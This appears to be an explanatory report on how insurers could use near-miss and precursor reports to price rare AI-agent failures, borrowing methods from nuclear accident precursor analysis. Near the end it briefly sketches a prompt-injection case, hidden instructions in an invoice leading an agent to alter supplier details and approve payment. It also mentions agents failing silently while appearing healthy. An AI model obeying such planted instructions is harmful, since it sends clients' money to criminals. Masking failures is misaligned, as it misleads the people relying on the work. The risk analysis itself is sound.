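# Near-miss and precursor reporting as early warning for pricing rare AI failures

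## What near-miss data is, and why paid claims warn too late about rare AI failures

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard, a correction or luck. Industries where accidents are rare but severe have collected near-miss reports for decades. The US nuclear regulator studies plant faults that could have led to reactor core damage, and pilots file confidential reports about errors that ended safely. The hope is that these smaller, more frequent events will reveal something about the rare, severe ones.

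Insurers have a similar problem with artificial intelligence. They usually set prices from paid claims, which are plentiful for car crashes and kitchen fires but barely exist for the worst things an AI system might do inside a business. Near misses might fill part of the gap, but whether they can depends on a few distinctions that people blur in everyday speech. These are easiest to explain with an invented case.

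### From hazard to claim

An accounting firm uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, to read invoices and draft bank transfers for its clients. The firm is a *deployer*, meaning it uses an AI system in its work. Another company, the developer, trained the underlying model. Because of a fault, the agent sometimes attaches one supplier's bank details to another supplier's invoice when their names are similar.

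That fault is a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm, and it can sit in the system for months without consequences. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) say a hazard becomes a "situation" once it meets the outside world, which here happens when the firm takes on a client with two similarly named suppliers. An incident can follow only after that, and they count as incidents both events that did harm and events that could have.

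The *near miss* happens in March, when the agent drafts a $400,000 transfer to the wrong supplier. A separate check finds that the account number doesn't match the supplier's file and blocks the transfer, and a clerk corrects the draft. The *harm event* happens in September, when the same fault produces another wrong draft while the check is down for a software update. The money goes out, the recipient turns out to be insolvent, and the client loses $400,000. There is a *claim* only after the client demands the money from the firm and the firm passes the demand to its professional liability insurer.

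*Precursor* is a broader term than near miss. It covers any event or degraded condition that forms part of a known path to a severe accident. The March draft was a precursor, and so was the software update, which would have left the payments unguarded that day even if the agent had made no mistake.

How useful the March event is to an insurer depends largely on two quantities. The *conditional probability of escalation* is the chance that a precursor would have become the severe accident, given what had already failed. If the check is down one working day in fifty and nothing else would stop a wrong transfer, about 2% of wrong drafts will turn into losses, with about 49 blocked transfers for every loss. The *reporting rate* is the share of precursors that somebody detects and reports. The clerk in March told nobody. If every clerk does the same, the reporting rate is zero and the insurer's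 file on the firm shows no problems until the autumn.

Blocked transfers could therefore serve as a *leading indicator*, a measure that changes before losses do, if someone counts them. Paid claims are a lagging indicator, with a longer delay than one might expect.

### How a loss reaches the price

*Experience rating* means setting a policyholder's premium from its own past record, usually of claims. In the textbook version, the insurer starts from the average premium for firms of the same type and adjusts it:

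premium = class premium × [Z × (actual losses ÷ expected losses) + (1 − Z)]

The weight Z, between 0 and 1, is how much the insurer trusts the firm's own record over the average for its class. A small firm with a short history gets a low Z. Suppose the class premium is $50,000 and Z is 0.2. With no claims, actual losses are zero and the premium drops to $40,000. If the accounting firm renews its policy in June, three months after its near miss, it gets the same discount as a rival whose agent has never drafted a wrong payment, because the formula has no term for near misses.

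September's loss will enter the formula late. The client may not notice it until the unpaid supplier complains. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong work while appearing healthy. Once the client discovers the loss, it makes a demand, the firm notifies its insurer, and an investigation and perhaps a lawsuit follow. They write that suits often resolve months or years after the incident, and that many settle out of court, which leaves the public record incomplete. Small disputes are slow too. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds in November 2022, and a Canadian small-claims tribunal ruled on it in February 2024.

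Insurers set aside a reserve when a claim arrives, before the final payment. Their actuaries add an allowance for harm that has happened but that nobody has reported yet. They estimate that allowance from how claims in earlier years grew over time, but a new kind of risk has no such history.

This delay matters more because the risk is changing quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that coding agents can finish without human help doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year lawsuit. An insurer that sets its 2028 prices from a 2026 loss may well be pricing a system that few customers still run. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from specialist AI cover, and Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* mentions industry figures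 who question the report's warnings partly for that reason. Their doubts concern how large a disaster might be, while the argument about delay depends only on courts being slow and software changing quickly.

### What a clean record shows

Even if courts were faster, the insurer would have too few claims to estimate how often rare failures happen. Suppose it has covered AI agents for 1,000 policy-years (a policy-year is one policy in force for one year) and has never received a claim for some severe type of failure. How high could the true rate of that failure be?

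If such failures arrive independently and at a constant rate of λ per policy-year, the probability of seeing none in 1,000 policy-years is e^(−1,000λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would turn up only one time in twenty:

e^(−1,000λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.003

That is about 3 in 1,000 a year. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, which puts the bound at roughly 3 ÷ n after n trials with no event.

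If a failure costs $20 million, the expected loss per policy per year is $60,000 at a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 and $200 at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The clean record is compatible with both rates and everything in between. To lower the upper bound to 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 policy-years without a claim. The first claim would not settle much either, since one claim in 1,000 policy-years moves the upper bound only from 3.0 to about 4.7 in 1,000.

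Even this calculation overstates what the data can show, because it assumes that failures strike policyholders independently. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a single defect could reach thousands of policyholders at once. For such a defect, 1,000 one-year policies on the same model are closer to one observation than to 1,000. The calculation's assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful when developers replace the model several times during the period.

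### The insurance market in late 2026

AI liability claims are still sparse, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, and most insurers have responded by narrowing what they cover. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in silent cover, meaning older policies that never mention AI but may still have to pay for its mistakes. They describe this exposure as unpriced.

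Exclusions are the usual remedy. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional clauses that took effect in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them. Under the broadest, general liability policies don't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The other two are narrower. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it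 to, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that the clauses are also spreading into professional liability policies, the type on which the accounting firm relies.

A few specialist insurers instead sell policies that expressly cover AI losses, with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Most companies have not bought one, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters (the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price). Hinton (2026) interviewed her for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 classes of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusion regimes. They found some losses expressly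 insured, some silently covered and some actively excluded.

Insurers are retreating because they know too little about how their customers use AI. CSIS argues that they cannot see which models their policyholders run, for what purpose, or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Members of the Lloyd's of London market said much the same in a survey by their trade association.

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) reach a similar verdict in the best-known formal assessment, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, an October 2025 summary for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank. They tested generative AI against the actuary Baruch Berliner's nine criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Under traditional insurance models, it violated three: the maximum possible loss, the average loss amount, and information asymmetry, meaning the customer knows far more about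 the risk than the insurer does. The full report from the Geneva Association (2025) adds that firms with past AI failures are the most likely to seek cover, so an insurer that charges everyone the same price will tend to attract the worst risks. The report notes that its ratings are subjective, and it expects AI losses to become frequent enough in the medium term to meet the loss-frequency criterion, a more hopeful view than the exclusions suggest.

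### The case that insurers will manage

Two law professors, Abraham and Sharkey (2026), predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about the insurability of AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI. They expect explicit AI cover to grow from today's "tiny bits", as cyber insurance did, and think courts should anticipate that growth when they decide AI cases. They also want lawyers to consider AI liability one category at a time, so that a problem in one category isn't assumed to affect the rest.

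Much of this is right. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. The article also quotes an insurance professional who says that traditional policies are already responding, for example when a doctor who uses AI faces a malpractice claim. The advice about categories also somewhat weakens an example that pessimists often use. CSIS illustrates the lack of a stable average loss with a spread from CAD 812, in the Air Canada case, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Underwriters would not group these losses together, because the first came from a chatbot's mistake and the second from a dispute over training data.

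Cyber insurance is a weaker precedent. Abraham and Sharkey call it a thriving business, worth $16.6 billion in the US alone. Trout and colleagues put the worldwide total at about the same sum, and cite estimates that insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses.

The optimistic argument works best for failures that happen often. Suppose AI agents at 1,000 insured firms cause modest payment errors at a rate of one claim per 20 policy-years. The insurer receives about 50 claims a year, with random variation of around 14% either way, and sees its costs rise within a renewal or two. It can raise premiums without learning that AI was the cause. If catastrophic errors instead occur at a rate of one claim per 10,000 policy-years, the same 1,000 policies will produce one such claim per decade on average, and until it arrives the premiums look like profit. Silent cover doesn't correct this,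 because an insurer whose policies never mention AI has no reason to record who uses it. Abraham and Sharkey could be right that insurance will pay the victims of AI, but insurers could still badly misprice rare disasters.

There are signs that AI failures are becoming rarer relative to use but more severe. In an index that Trout and colleagues present, public incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80% over the period. The largest individual losses seem to have grown over the same years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. If the pattern holds, insurers will learn less and less from claims about the losses that matter most.

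Insurers can sometimes price a rare risk even when claims are scarce. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious reactor incidents at roughly 1 in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time gave a figure of 1 in 20,000. A later study, which Trout and colleagues cite, found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The insurers had very few accidents to count, so they must have drawn on something besides paid claims.

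Whether near misses can do the same for AI depends on whether precursors provide usable information about rare losses and whether insurers will get to see them. The blocked transfer in March is useful to an insurer only if firms with many blocked transfers are the ones that later lose large sums, and it is just as possible that they are the firms with the best checks. Insurers may also not hear about such events. The clerk who corrected the draft had no reason to tell anyone, and the firm could have lost a $10,000 discount by reporting the near miss.

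## What statistical theory says about estimating a rare failure from its precursors

An insurer that did hear about the blocked transfer in March would still have to turn it into a price. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the late 1970s, when they wanted to estimate how often a reactor core would melt. US commercial reactors had by then run for about 310 reactor-years without a melt. The engineers multiplied the rate of a more common event, which they could count, by the chance that such an event would lead to a melt. Most of the difficulty is in estimating that chance.

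### From an event tree to a rate

Suppose the accounting firm's bank phones to confirm any payment to an unfamiliar account. A wrong draft now has to get past two barriers before anyone loses money. The firm's software check is down one working day in fifty, as before, and the bank's call misses one wrong payment in twenty. An event tree lists what can happen next:

| After the agent drafts a wrong transfer | Probability | Result |
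|---|---|---|
| The software check blocks it | 49/50 = 0.98 | Near miss |
| The check is down, but the bank's call catches it | 1/50 × 19/20 = 0.019 | Near miss |
| The check is down and the call misses it | 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.001 | Loss |

The conditional probability of escalation for a wrong draft is therefore 1 in 1,000. If the agent produces 0.2 wrong drafts per policy-year, or one every five years, the expected rate of losses is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 per policy-year. Agents fail in other ways too, such as paying an invoice twice. Each type of precursor has its own tree, and the severe-failure rate is the sum over all the types:

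rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ

Here f is how often a type of precursor occurs, and p is its conditional probability of escalation.

The formula shows that a simple surcharge for near misses would be a mistake, because a safer firm could pay more. A firm with 40 wrong drafts a year and an escalation probability of 1 in 1,000 should expect 0.04 losses a year. A firm with four wrong drafts a year and an escalation probability of 1 in 20 should expect 0.2, five times as many, but would pay a smaller surcharge.

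The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes this kind of method as decomposition and cites the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong on its advantages. For example, different experts can estimate different parts, and an error in one part may offset an error in another.

An analyst can also add up precursors one at a time, giving each event a probability that reflects what had already failed. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, did this for US reactors. They took the formula from Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*:

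rate = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) ÷ T

Each P is an event's conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the nuclear version of the chance of escalation. Engineers calculate it from event trees far larger than the one above. T is the number of reactor-years.

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) expresses the expected number of accidents as a sum over all possible dangerous conditions. Each term is the chance that the condition arises times the chance that it then leads to core damage. In practice, the sum uses the conditions that did arise in place of the full list. The paper treats the number of precursors as a Poisson variable, meaning that they occur independently at a steady average rate. It treats each precursor's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) as an independent random draw between zero and one.

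### A worked price

Now suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like this one for a year. It receives no claims and 200 reports of wrong drafts. Assume for now that the firms report every wrong draft.

The frequency is the easy part. In the Bayesian version of the method, the insurer starts with a prior distribution, which describes what it believes before seeing the reports. The usual choice for a frequency is a gamma distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, act like an earlier record of a precursors in b policy-years. After n new precursors in T policy-years, the updated distribution is another gamma:

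Gamma(a, b) → Gamma(a + n, b + T), with mean (a + n) ÷ (b + T)

If a is 2 and b is 10, the insurer starts with a guess of 0.2 wrong drafts per policy-year and gives it very little weight. After the year's reports, the mean is 202 ÷ 1,010 = 0.2, with a 95% range of about 0.17 to 0.23.

The insurer is much less sure about escalation. Its engineers' best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but they think it could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Multiplying by the frequency gives 0.0002 severe failures per policy-year, with a range of 0.00002 to 0.002. If a failure costs $20 million, the expected loss per policy is $4,000, but could be anywhere from $400 to $40,000. Based on the clean claims record alone, it could have been as high as about $60,000. Precursors have given the insurer a central estimate, which it didn't have before, but have lowered the upper bound by only a third.

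Almost all of this range comes from uncertainty about escalation. The range extends a factor of about 10.04 either side of the estimate, and would still extend a factor of 10 if the insurer knew the frequency exactly. Reports from 100,000 firms would only reduce the factor to about 10.

Near misses improve on the claims record only if the insurer learns the escalation probability from another source, such as outage logs for the software check or deliberate tests of the bank's phone calls. None of the 200 wrong drafts became a loss, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on escalation at 3 ÷ 200, or 0.015. Multiplying this by the frequency of 0.2 per policy-year gives 0.003 per policy-year, the same bound that the insurer already had from its claims. The bounds match because, with n precursors in T policy-years, the bound on escalation is 3 ÷ n and the frequency is n ÷ T, so n cancels and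 leaves 3 ÷ T.

The $4,000 is also a little too low for a premium. An insurer has to cover its average loss, and the possibility of much higher escalation probabilities raises that average. If the engineers' uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale (a lognormal distribution), the mean escalation probability is about 1 in 500, and the expected loss doubles to $8,000. The year without claims reverses most of that increase because it makes high escalation probabilities less likely. At an escalation probability of 1 in 100, for example, there would have been an 86% chance of at least one claim from 200 precursors. A Bayesian update on the year without claims gives an expected loss of roughly $4,700 and lowers the top of the range from 0.002 to about 0.001.

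The insurer could instead count only the wrong drafts that got past the software check, about four in the year. Only one barrier remains after that check, so estimating the escalation probability of 1 in 20 takes less guesswork, but a count of four could easily have been two or six by chance. The National Academy of Engineering describes a similar trade-off in deciding which events companies must report. If the threshold is too high, the system misses serious events that nobody anticipated, and if it is too low, false alarms swamp the analysts. The Academy adds that it may be impossible to define a reportable precursor precisely for a new technology.

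Statisticians have other techniques for rare events. Extreme value theory, for example, extrapolates from the largest values in a dataset.

### Detecting a change in risk

Precursors are far better at showing that a risk has changed. When the insurer expects 200 reports a year, chance moves the count by about 14 either way, so a rise to 400 is unmistakable. The insurer probably wouldn't have to wait until the end of the year, because it would normally get about 17 reports a month, give or take four, and 33 in one month would already suggest a change.

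Claims would give the insurer almost no sign that the risk had doubled. At 0.0002 per policy-year, it expects 0.2 severe claims a year from its 1,000 policies, and after a doubling it expects 0.4. The chance of a year without any severe claim falls from 82% to 67%, so most years would still have none. Even an insurer that knew the old rate exactly would need about 20 years at the new rate before the expected excess in claims reached two standard deviations.

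This advantage holds only if the reporting rate and the escalation probability both stay constant. An insurer never observes the frequency of precursors directly. What it observes is

reports per policy-year = f × r

where r is the reporting rate. Two hundred reports could mean 200 wrong drafts that the firms reported in full. They could also mean 2,000 wrong drafts of which the firms reported a tenth, in which case the expected rate of severe failures is 0.002 instead of 0.0002. In the same way, a rise from 200 reports to 400 could mean that agents are making twice as many mistakes or that clerks are reporting twice as many of them. The counts are identical in both cases, and no statistical method can tell them apart without outside information.

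Reporting rates often change for reasons unrelated to risk. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, notes that from 1984 a rule required US plants to file detailed reports on every event involving a reactor trip (an automatic or manual shutdown). Analysts also revised their selection criteria and risk models several times, and Sattison concludes that reading overall risk trends from the published reports would be inappropriate.

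Unreported events cause a different error, and Cottrell and colleagues call them a major source of underestimation. Some plants lost their main feedwater, the water supply that normally carries heat away from the reactor, more than once a year but usually did not have to report it. Cottrell and colleagues estimated how often this happened and ran the estimate through an event tree. An insurer could make a similar correction if it measured the reporting rate, r. Suppose auditors read a sample of agent logs and find 50 wrong drafts, of which the firms had reported ten. Then r is about 20%, and the insurer would multiply its count by five.

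Changes in escalation can be even more misleading. Suppose a new version of the agent makes half as many mistakes, but the remaining ones look more convincing, and the escalation probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. Reports fall from 200 to 100, but the expected rate of severe failures doubles from 0.0002 to 0.0004. An insurer that watched only the number of reports would offer a discount despite the higher risk.

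### An early dispute over how to count a near miss

The nuclear engineers disagreed almost immediately about how much weight to give a near miss. Apostolakis and Mosleh used the record of 310 reactor-years without a core melt, but they also counted a serious fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as 0.03 core melts. They then combined this record with the estimate from the Reactor Safety Study, a government report of the time, which they treated as an expert's opinion. After considering the study's critics, they judged that its estimate was probably too low by a factor of 10.

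Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, noticed that Apostolakis and Mosleh's result made no sense. The adjusted expert opinion carried the same weight as a record of one melt in 6,667 reactor-years, so adding 0.03 melts in 310 reactor-years should have changed almost nothing. Simple pooling gives 1.03 ÷ 6,977, or about 1.5 in 10,000, but their most likely value was 1.8 in 100,000, about one-eighth as high. The meager operating record had nearly canceled their judgment that the government study was too optimistic.

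Easterling traced the problem to their prior, a gamma distribution with a = 0.12 and b = 120. A gamma distribution has the same shape as the likelihood for a − 1 events in b years, so this prior was equivalent to observing −0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years. When the two sources were combined, the negative melts canceled most of the one melt in the expert opinion.

In their *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh accepted that their prior gave too much weight to very small frequencies, but pointed out that this affected the most likely value more than the other results. Their mean was 1.7 in 10,000, against 2.9 in 10,000 under their critics' approach. An insurance premium depends on the mean, so the price would have changed by a factor of 1.7, even though the most likely value changed by a factor of eight.

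Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, raised a second objection, that Apostolakis and Mosleh had used Bayes' theorem backward by putting the data in the prior and the opinion where new data normally goes. They answered that the theorem accepts any kind of evidence in either place, and that even counting takes judgment. Their first *Reply* (1979) gave the example of emergency shutdown systems. From the same operating experience, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while one interpretation by the Electric Power Research Institute was zero failures in 114,332 tests.

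Apostolakis and Mosleh have the better argument on this point, and AI insurers would soon face the problem they describe. If an agent drafts the same wrong transfer three times before a clerk fixes the supplier's record, someone has to decide whether to count one precursor or three, and whether to measure exposure in transfers, tasks or policy-years. Easterling's warning is more useful, though, because an insurer can apply his check in one line, by restating its prior as imaginary events in imaginary years and seeing whether it would be willing to defend them.

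### Counting the same danger twice

The sum of conditional probabilities tends to be too high, partly because it can count the same event twice. In the accounting example, counting all 200 wrong drafts at 1 in 1,000 gives 0.2 expected losses, and counting only the four that got past the check, at 1 in 20, also gives 0.2. Either calculation is fine, but an insurer that treats them as separate types of precursor and adds them will get 0.4, even though the four drafts are already among the 200.

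Counting outages of the software check separately would also count the same risk twice. An outage is dangerous only because the agent might produce a wrong draft while it lasts, and the first calculation already includes that possibility. Cottrell and colleagues avoided this double counting by summing only precursors in which an event, such as a loss of outside power, had started an accident sequence. They left out failures of standby equipment that occurred without such an event.

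They still found a less obvious form of double counting in their results. Suppose 100 wrong drafts reach the check and it fails twice. An analyst gives those two events a failure probability of 1. The other 98 drafts could also have got through, so the analyst gives each of them the average failure probability of 2%. The total is 2 + (98 × 0.02) = 3.96 failures, when only two occurred. More generally, with i failures in N events, the analyst counts

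i + (N − i) × (i ÷ N) ≈ 2i

when failures are rare. The two failures enter the calculation once as events and again through the average that they produced. Cottrell and colleagues took most of their failure data from routine tests, and they put the overcount at between one and two times for each branch of a tree, depending on how closely the failure was connected to the event that started the sequence. They acknowledged that their overall estimate was biased.

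Wheatley and colleagues find another overcount in how the regulator scores real accidents. It gave the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a CCDP of 1 because the core was damaged. But the relief valve that stuck open could have closed, so the same circumstances would not damage the core every time.

Later statisticians tried to remove the bias. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, showed that the sum of conditional probabilities overestimates the accident rate, and proposed a Bayesian method that uses both the successes and the failures of safety systems. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared the sum with three alternative estimators on reactor data from 1990 to 1993. It could measure only how far the methods differed, since nobody knows the true rate.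 Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, avoided this problem by testing several estimators on simulated data, where the true rate is known.

An AI insurer can probably leave these refinements for later, because overstating a risk by a factor of two is a modest error when its estimate of the escalation probability could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction.

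### When failures come together

A more serious error, in the opposite direction, makes the estimate too low. The event tree multiplied 1/50 by 1/20, which is correct only if the software check and the bank's call fail independently. Suppose the check compares each draft with the supplier's file, and the clerk who takes the bank's call looks at the same file. If the agent has written the wrong account number into that file, the payment will pass both barriers.

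Cottrell and colleagues handled shared causes with what engineers call the beta-factor method. If two identical safeguards each fail with probability A, and a fraction β of those failures have a cause that disables both, then

probability that both fail = (1 − β)A² + βA

Two checks that each fail one time in 50 will fail together one time in 2,500 if their failures are independent. If 10% of the failures have a shared cause, the checks will fail together about one time in 420 (a probability of 0.00236), which is about six times as often. Cottrell and colleagues could not apply such corrections everywhere. They multiplied the separate probabilities where two systems had not been seen to fail, and warned that this would be too optimistic if, for instance, the same badly trained crew maintained both.

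Precursor data can expose this kind of mistake. The National Academy of Engineering points out that positively correlated failures occur together more often than a model that assumes independence would predict. In the example, an outage rate of one day in 50 implies that about four of the 200 wrong drafts should get past the check if the failures are independent. If 15 do, the check is failing more often when the agent's draft is wrong, and the insurer should raise its escalation probability.

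Safeguards may also behave differently in a crisis. A bank employee who reliably catches one odd payment in a quiet week may miss many on a morning when a faulty update has produced 300. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) addresses the equivalent problem in engineered systems. A safety system's failure probability in an accident differs from its failure probability in normal operation, but the two are almost certainly correlated because they depend on the same components. A copula is a function that joins two distributions into one with a chosen degree of dependence. An analyst can use it to inform the accident estimate with data from normal operation, without treating the two probabilities as equal. *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* (Bier and Yi, 1995) is an earlier approach to dependence.

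A shared model can also make wrong drafts arrive in batches. If each faulty update affects 20 firms, the insurer's 200 reports come from only ten independent events, and the standard deviation of the yearly count is about 63 instead of 14. A rise from 200 to 260 could then easily be chance, although a doubling would still stand out.

The nuclear record contains an extreme case. For Japan, South Korea and India, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a core damage frequency of 1.4 in 10,000 reactor-years from precursors unrelated to the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Seven events at two neighboring plants during that disaster, all caused by one earthquake and the tsunami that followed, add another 12.1 in 10,000. An analyst with only the other precursors would have had no reason to expect such a large increase.

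### Failures that no model contains

A precursor can enter the sum only if analysts have a tree that includes it. Wheatley and colleagues report that the US regulator's risk models missed 30% of the significant precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010. Sattison notes that in 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors, plus 53 potentially significant events that they lacked the information to analyze or found impractical to analyze. Leaving such events out of the sum has the same effect as giving them an escalation probability of zero.

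In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018), Everett and Dezfuli argue that risk models systematically underestimate the probability of failure because they typically include only known causes. Known causes can be a small fraction of all the causes, especially in new systems. Their example is the space shuttle.

Precursors can reveal gaps in a risk model as well as supply data for it. *Accident precursors, near misses, and warning signs* (Saleh, Saltmarsh and colleagues, 2013) describes them as opportunities to find accident sequences that analysts had overlooked. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process Through Application on the Space Shuttle Orbiter* (Maggio, Groen and colleagues) used precursor analysis to connect risk models, which often rely on historical or generic failure statistics, with the anomalies that engineers saw in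 the shuttle. Other hybrid methods combine sparse records from several sources, as *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (Yang, Khan and Lye, 2013) did for oil spills.

Wheatley and colleagues' hybrid shows how much precision is available when the model is good. Counting only actual accidents, they found five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from 1 to 10. Pooling precursors for US reactors since 1980, they estimated 0.6 per 10,000, with an 80% range from 0.4 to 0.8. The second range is much tighter, and it also describes a more specific group of reactors. But it relies on the event trees being complete and representative, and they warn that it may not fully capture rare accidents beyond what the plants were designed to withstand.

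An honest version of the formula for AI would therefore have one more term:

rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ + u

where u is the rate of severe failures that don't begin with any precursor on the insurer's list. The usual sum leaves u out, and so assumes that minor and severe failures share their causes. Researchers have tested that assumption in other industries, but it is easy to see how it could fail for the accounting firm. A criminal might hide instructions in an invoice that lead the agent to change a supplier's details and approve the payment with all the paperwork in order. Years of data on mixed-up supplier names would say nothing about how often that happens.

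Suppose u is 0.0005 per policy-year, on top of the 0.0002 from wrong drafts. If wrong drafts double, the insurer's estimate doubles too, but the true rate rises by only 29%, from 0.0007 to 0.0009. If the developer fixes the name-matching fault completely, reports stop and the insurer's estimate drops to zero, but the true rate is still 0.0005, more than twice the rate the insurer charged for before the fix.

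## The record of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident precursor program

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored real events this way since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program has compulsory reports, detailed plant models and full-time analysts, so its record is a fair guide to what the method can do under good conditions.

### Why the program began

In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC examined the Reactor Safety Study, the government report that Apostolakis and Mosleh would soon treat as an expert's opinion. The group advised the agency to learn more from operating experience and to use the study's methods to analyze precursors as they occurred. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, and the precursor program started that summer.

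The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists among past events a relief valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, 18 months before one did at Three Mile Island. Analysts later estimated the chance that the Davis-Besse event would have led to core damage, its CCDP, at 1 in 1,000.

But that score would not have made the event stand out. Between the start of 1977 and the accident, 15 other events scored at least 1 in 1,000, and 11 of them scored higher than it did. The highest was an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California, at 3 in 10. An engineer looking for the next accident would probably have started there. This matters less for an insurer, because a premium depends on the total risk, not on which accident comes first.

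Sattison thinks the urgency after Three Mile Island also narrowed the program. Analysts concentrated on how close each event had come to core damage and gave less attention to which types of precursor occurred most often.

### From a plant's report to a probability

Federal rules require a plant to file a licensee event report when, for example, a safety function fails or the plant departs from the terms of its license. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", because penalties can be severe and NRC inspectors work full-time at every plant.

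Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports, which have recently numbered about 100 to 200 a year. They screen out roughly 85% because those reports meet none of the criteria, such as a failed safety system or a reactor trip with complications. NRC analysts review the rest. They can often rule out an event with a simple worst-case calculation, or adopt a risk estimate that the agency's inspection program has already made.

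The NRC analyzes the remaining events in detail, using a computer model of each plant made of event trees and fault trees (a fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it). The analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed in the model and leaves everything else at its normal chance of failing. The analyst then considers what the crew could have repaired or worked around, and calculates the probability of core damage.

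If the event could have started an accident, as a reactor trip or a loss of power from the grid could, the result is a CCDP. If equipment was broken but nothing called on it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In simplified form:

increase = (core damage rate with the fault − normal rate) × duration

Suppose a plant's normal rate of core damage is 2 in 100,000 per year, and the rate rises to 6 in 100,000 when a backup generator is broken. If the generator stays broken for 94 days, the added probability of core damage is 4 in 100,000 × 94/365, or about 1 in 100,000.

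Analysts also look for failures that overlapped in time. A pump might fail a test 20 days after a reactor trip, and engineers might conclude that it would have failed during the trip too. The trip then gets a higher score, even though nobody needed the pump that day. A second analyst and a manager check every result, and the plant has 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis before the NRC finalizes it.

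The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives the thresholds:

| CCDP, or increase in core damage probability | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in a million | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The lowest threshold can be higher for a reactor trip or similar event. The NRC calculates the plant's CCDP for a permanent loss of feedwater or of the condenser, which normally removes the reactor's heat, and uses that figure as the threshold if it is above 1 in a million.

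### A transformer fire that didn't count

On March 21, 2024, a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also badly damaged a second transformer, which cut off grid power to one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment. A diesel generator started and supplied that set. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. Meanwhile, the valves that control feedwater had switched to manual. Too much water flowed in, the reactor cooled, and its pressure fell far enough to trigger the emergency injection signal, but the pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water.

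*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists the Waterford fire among the events that were not precursors. The analyst modeled a reactor trip with the second transformer lost and calculated a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million. The risk was low despite the dramatic fire because the generator worked and the other set of safety equipment still had grid power.

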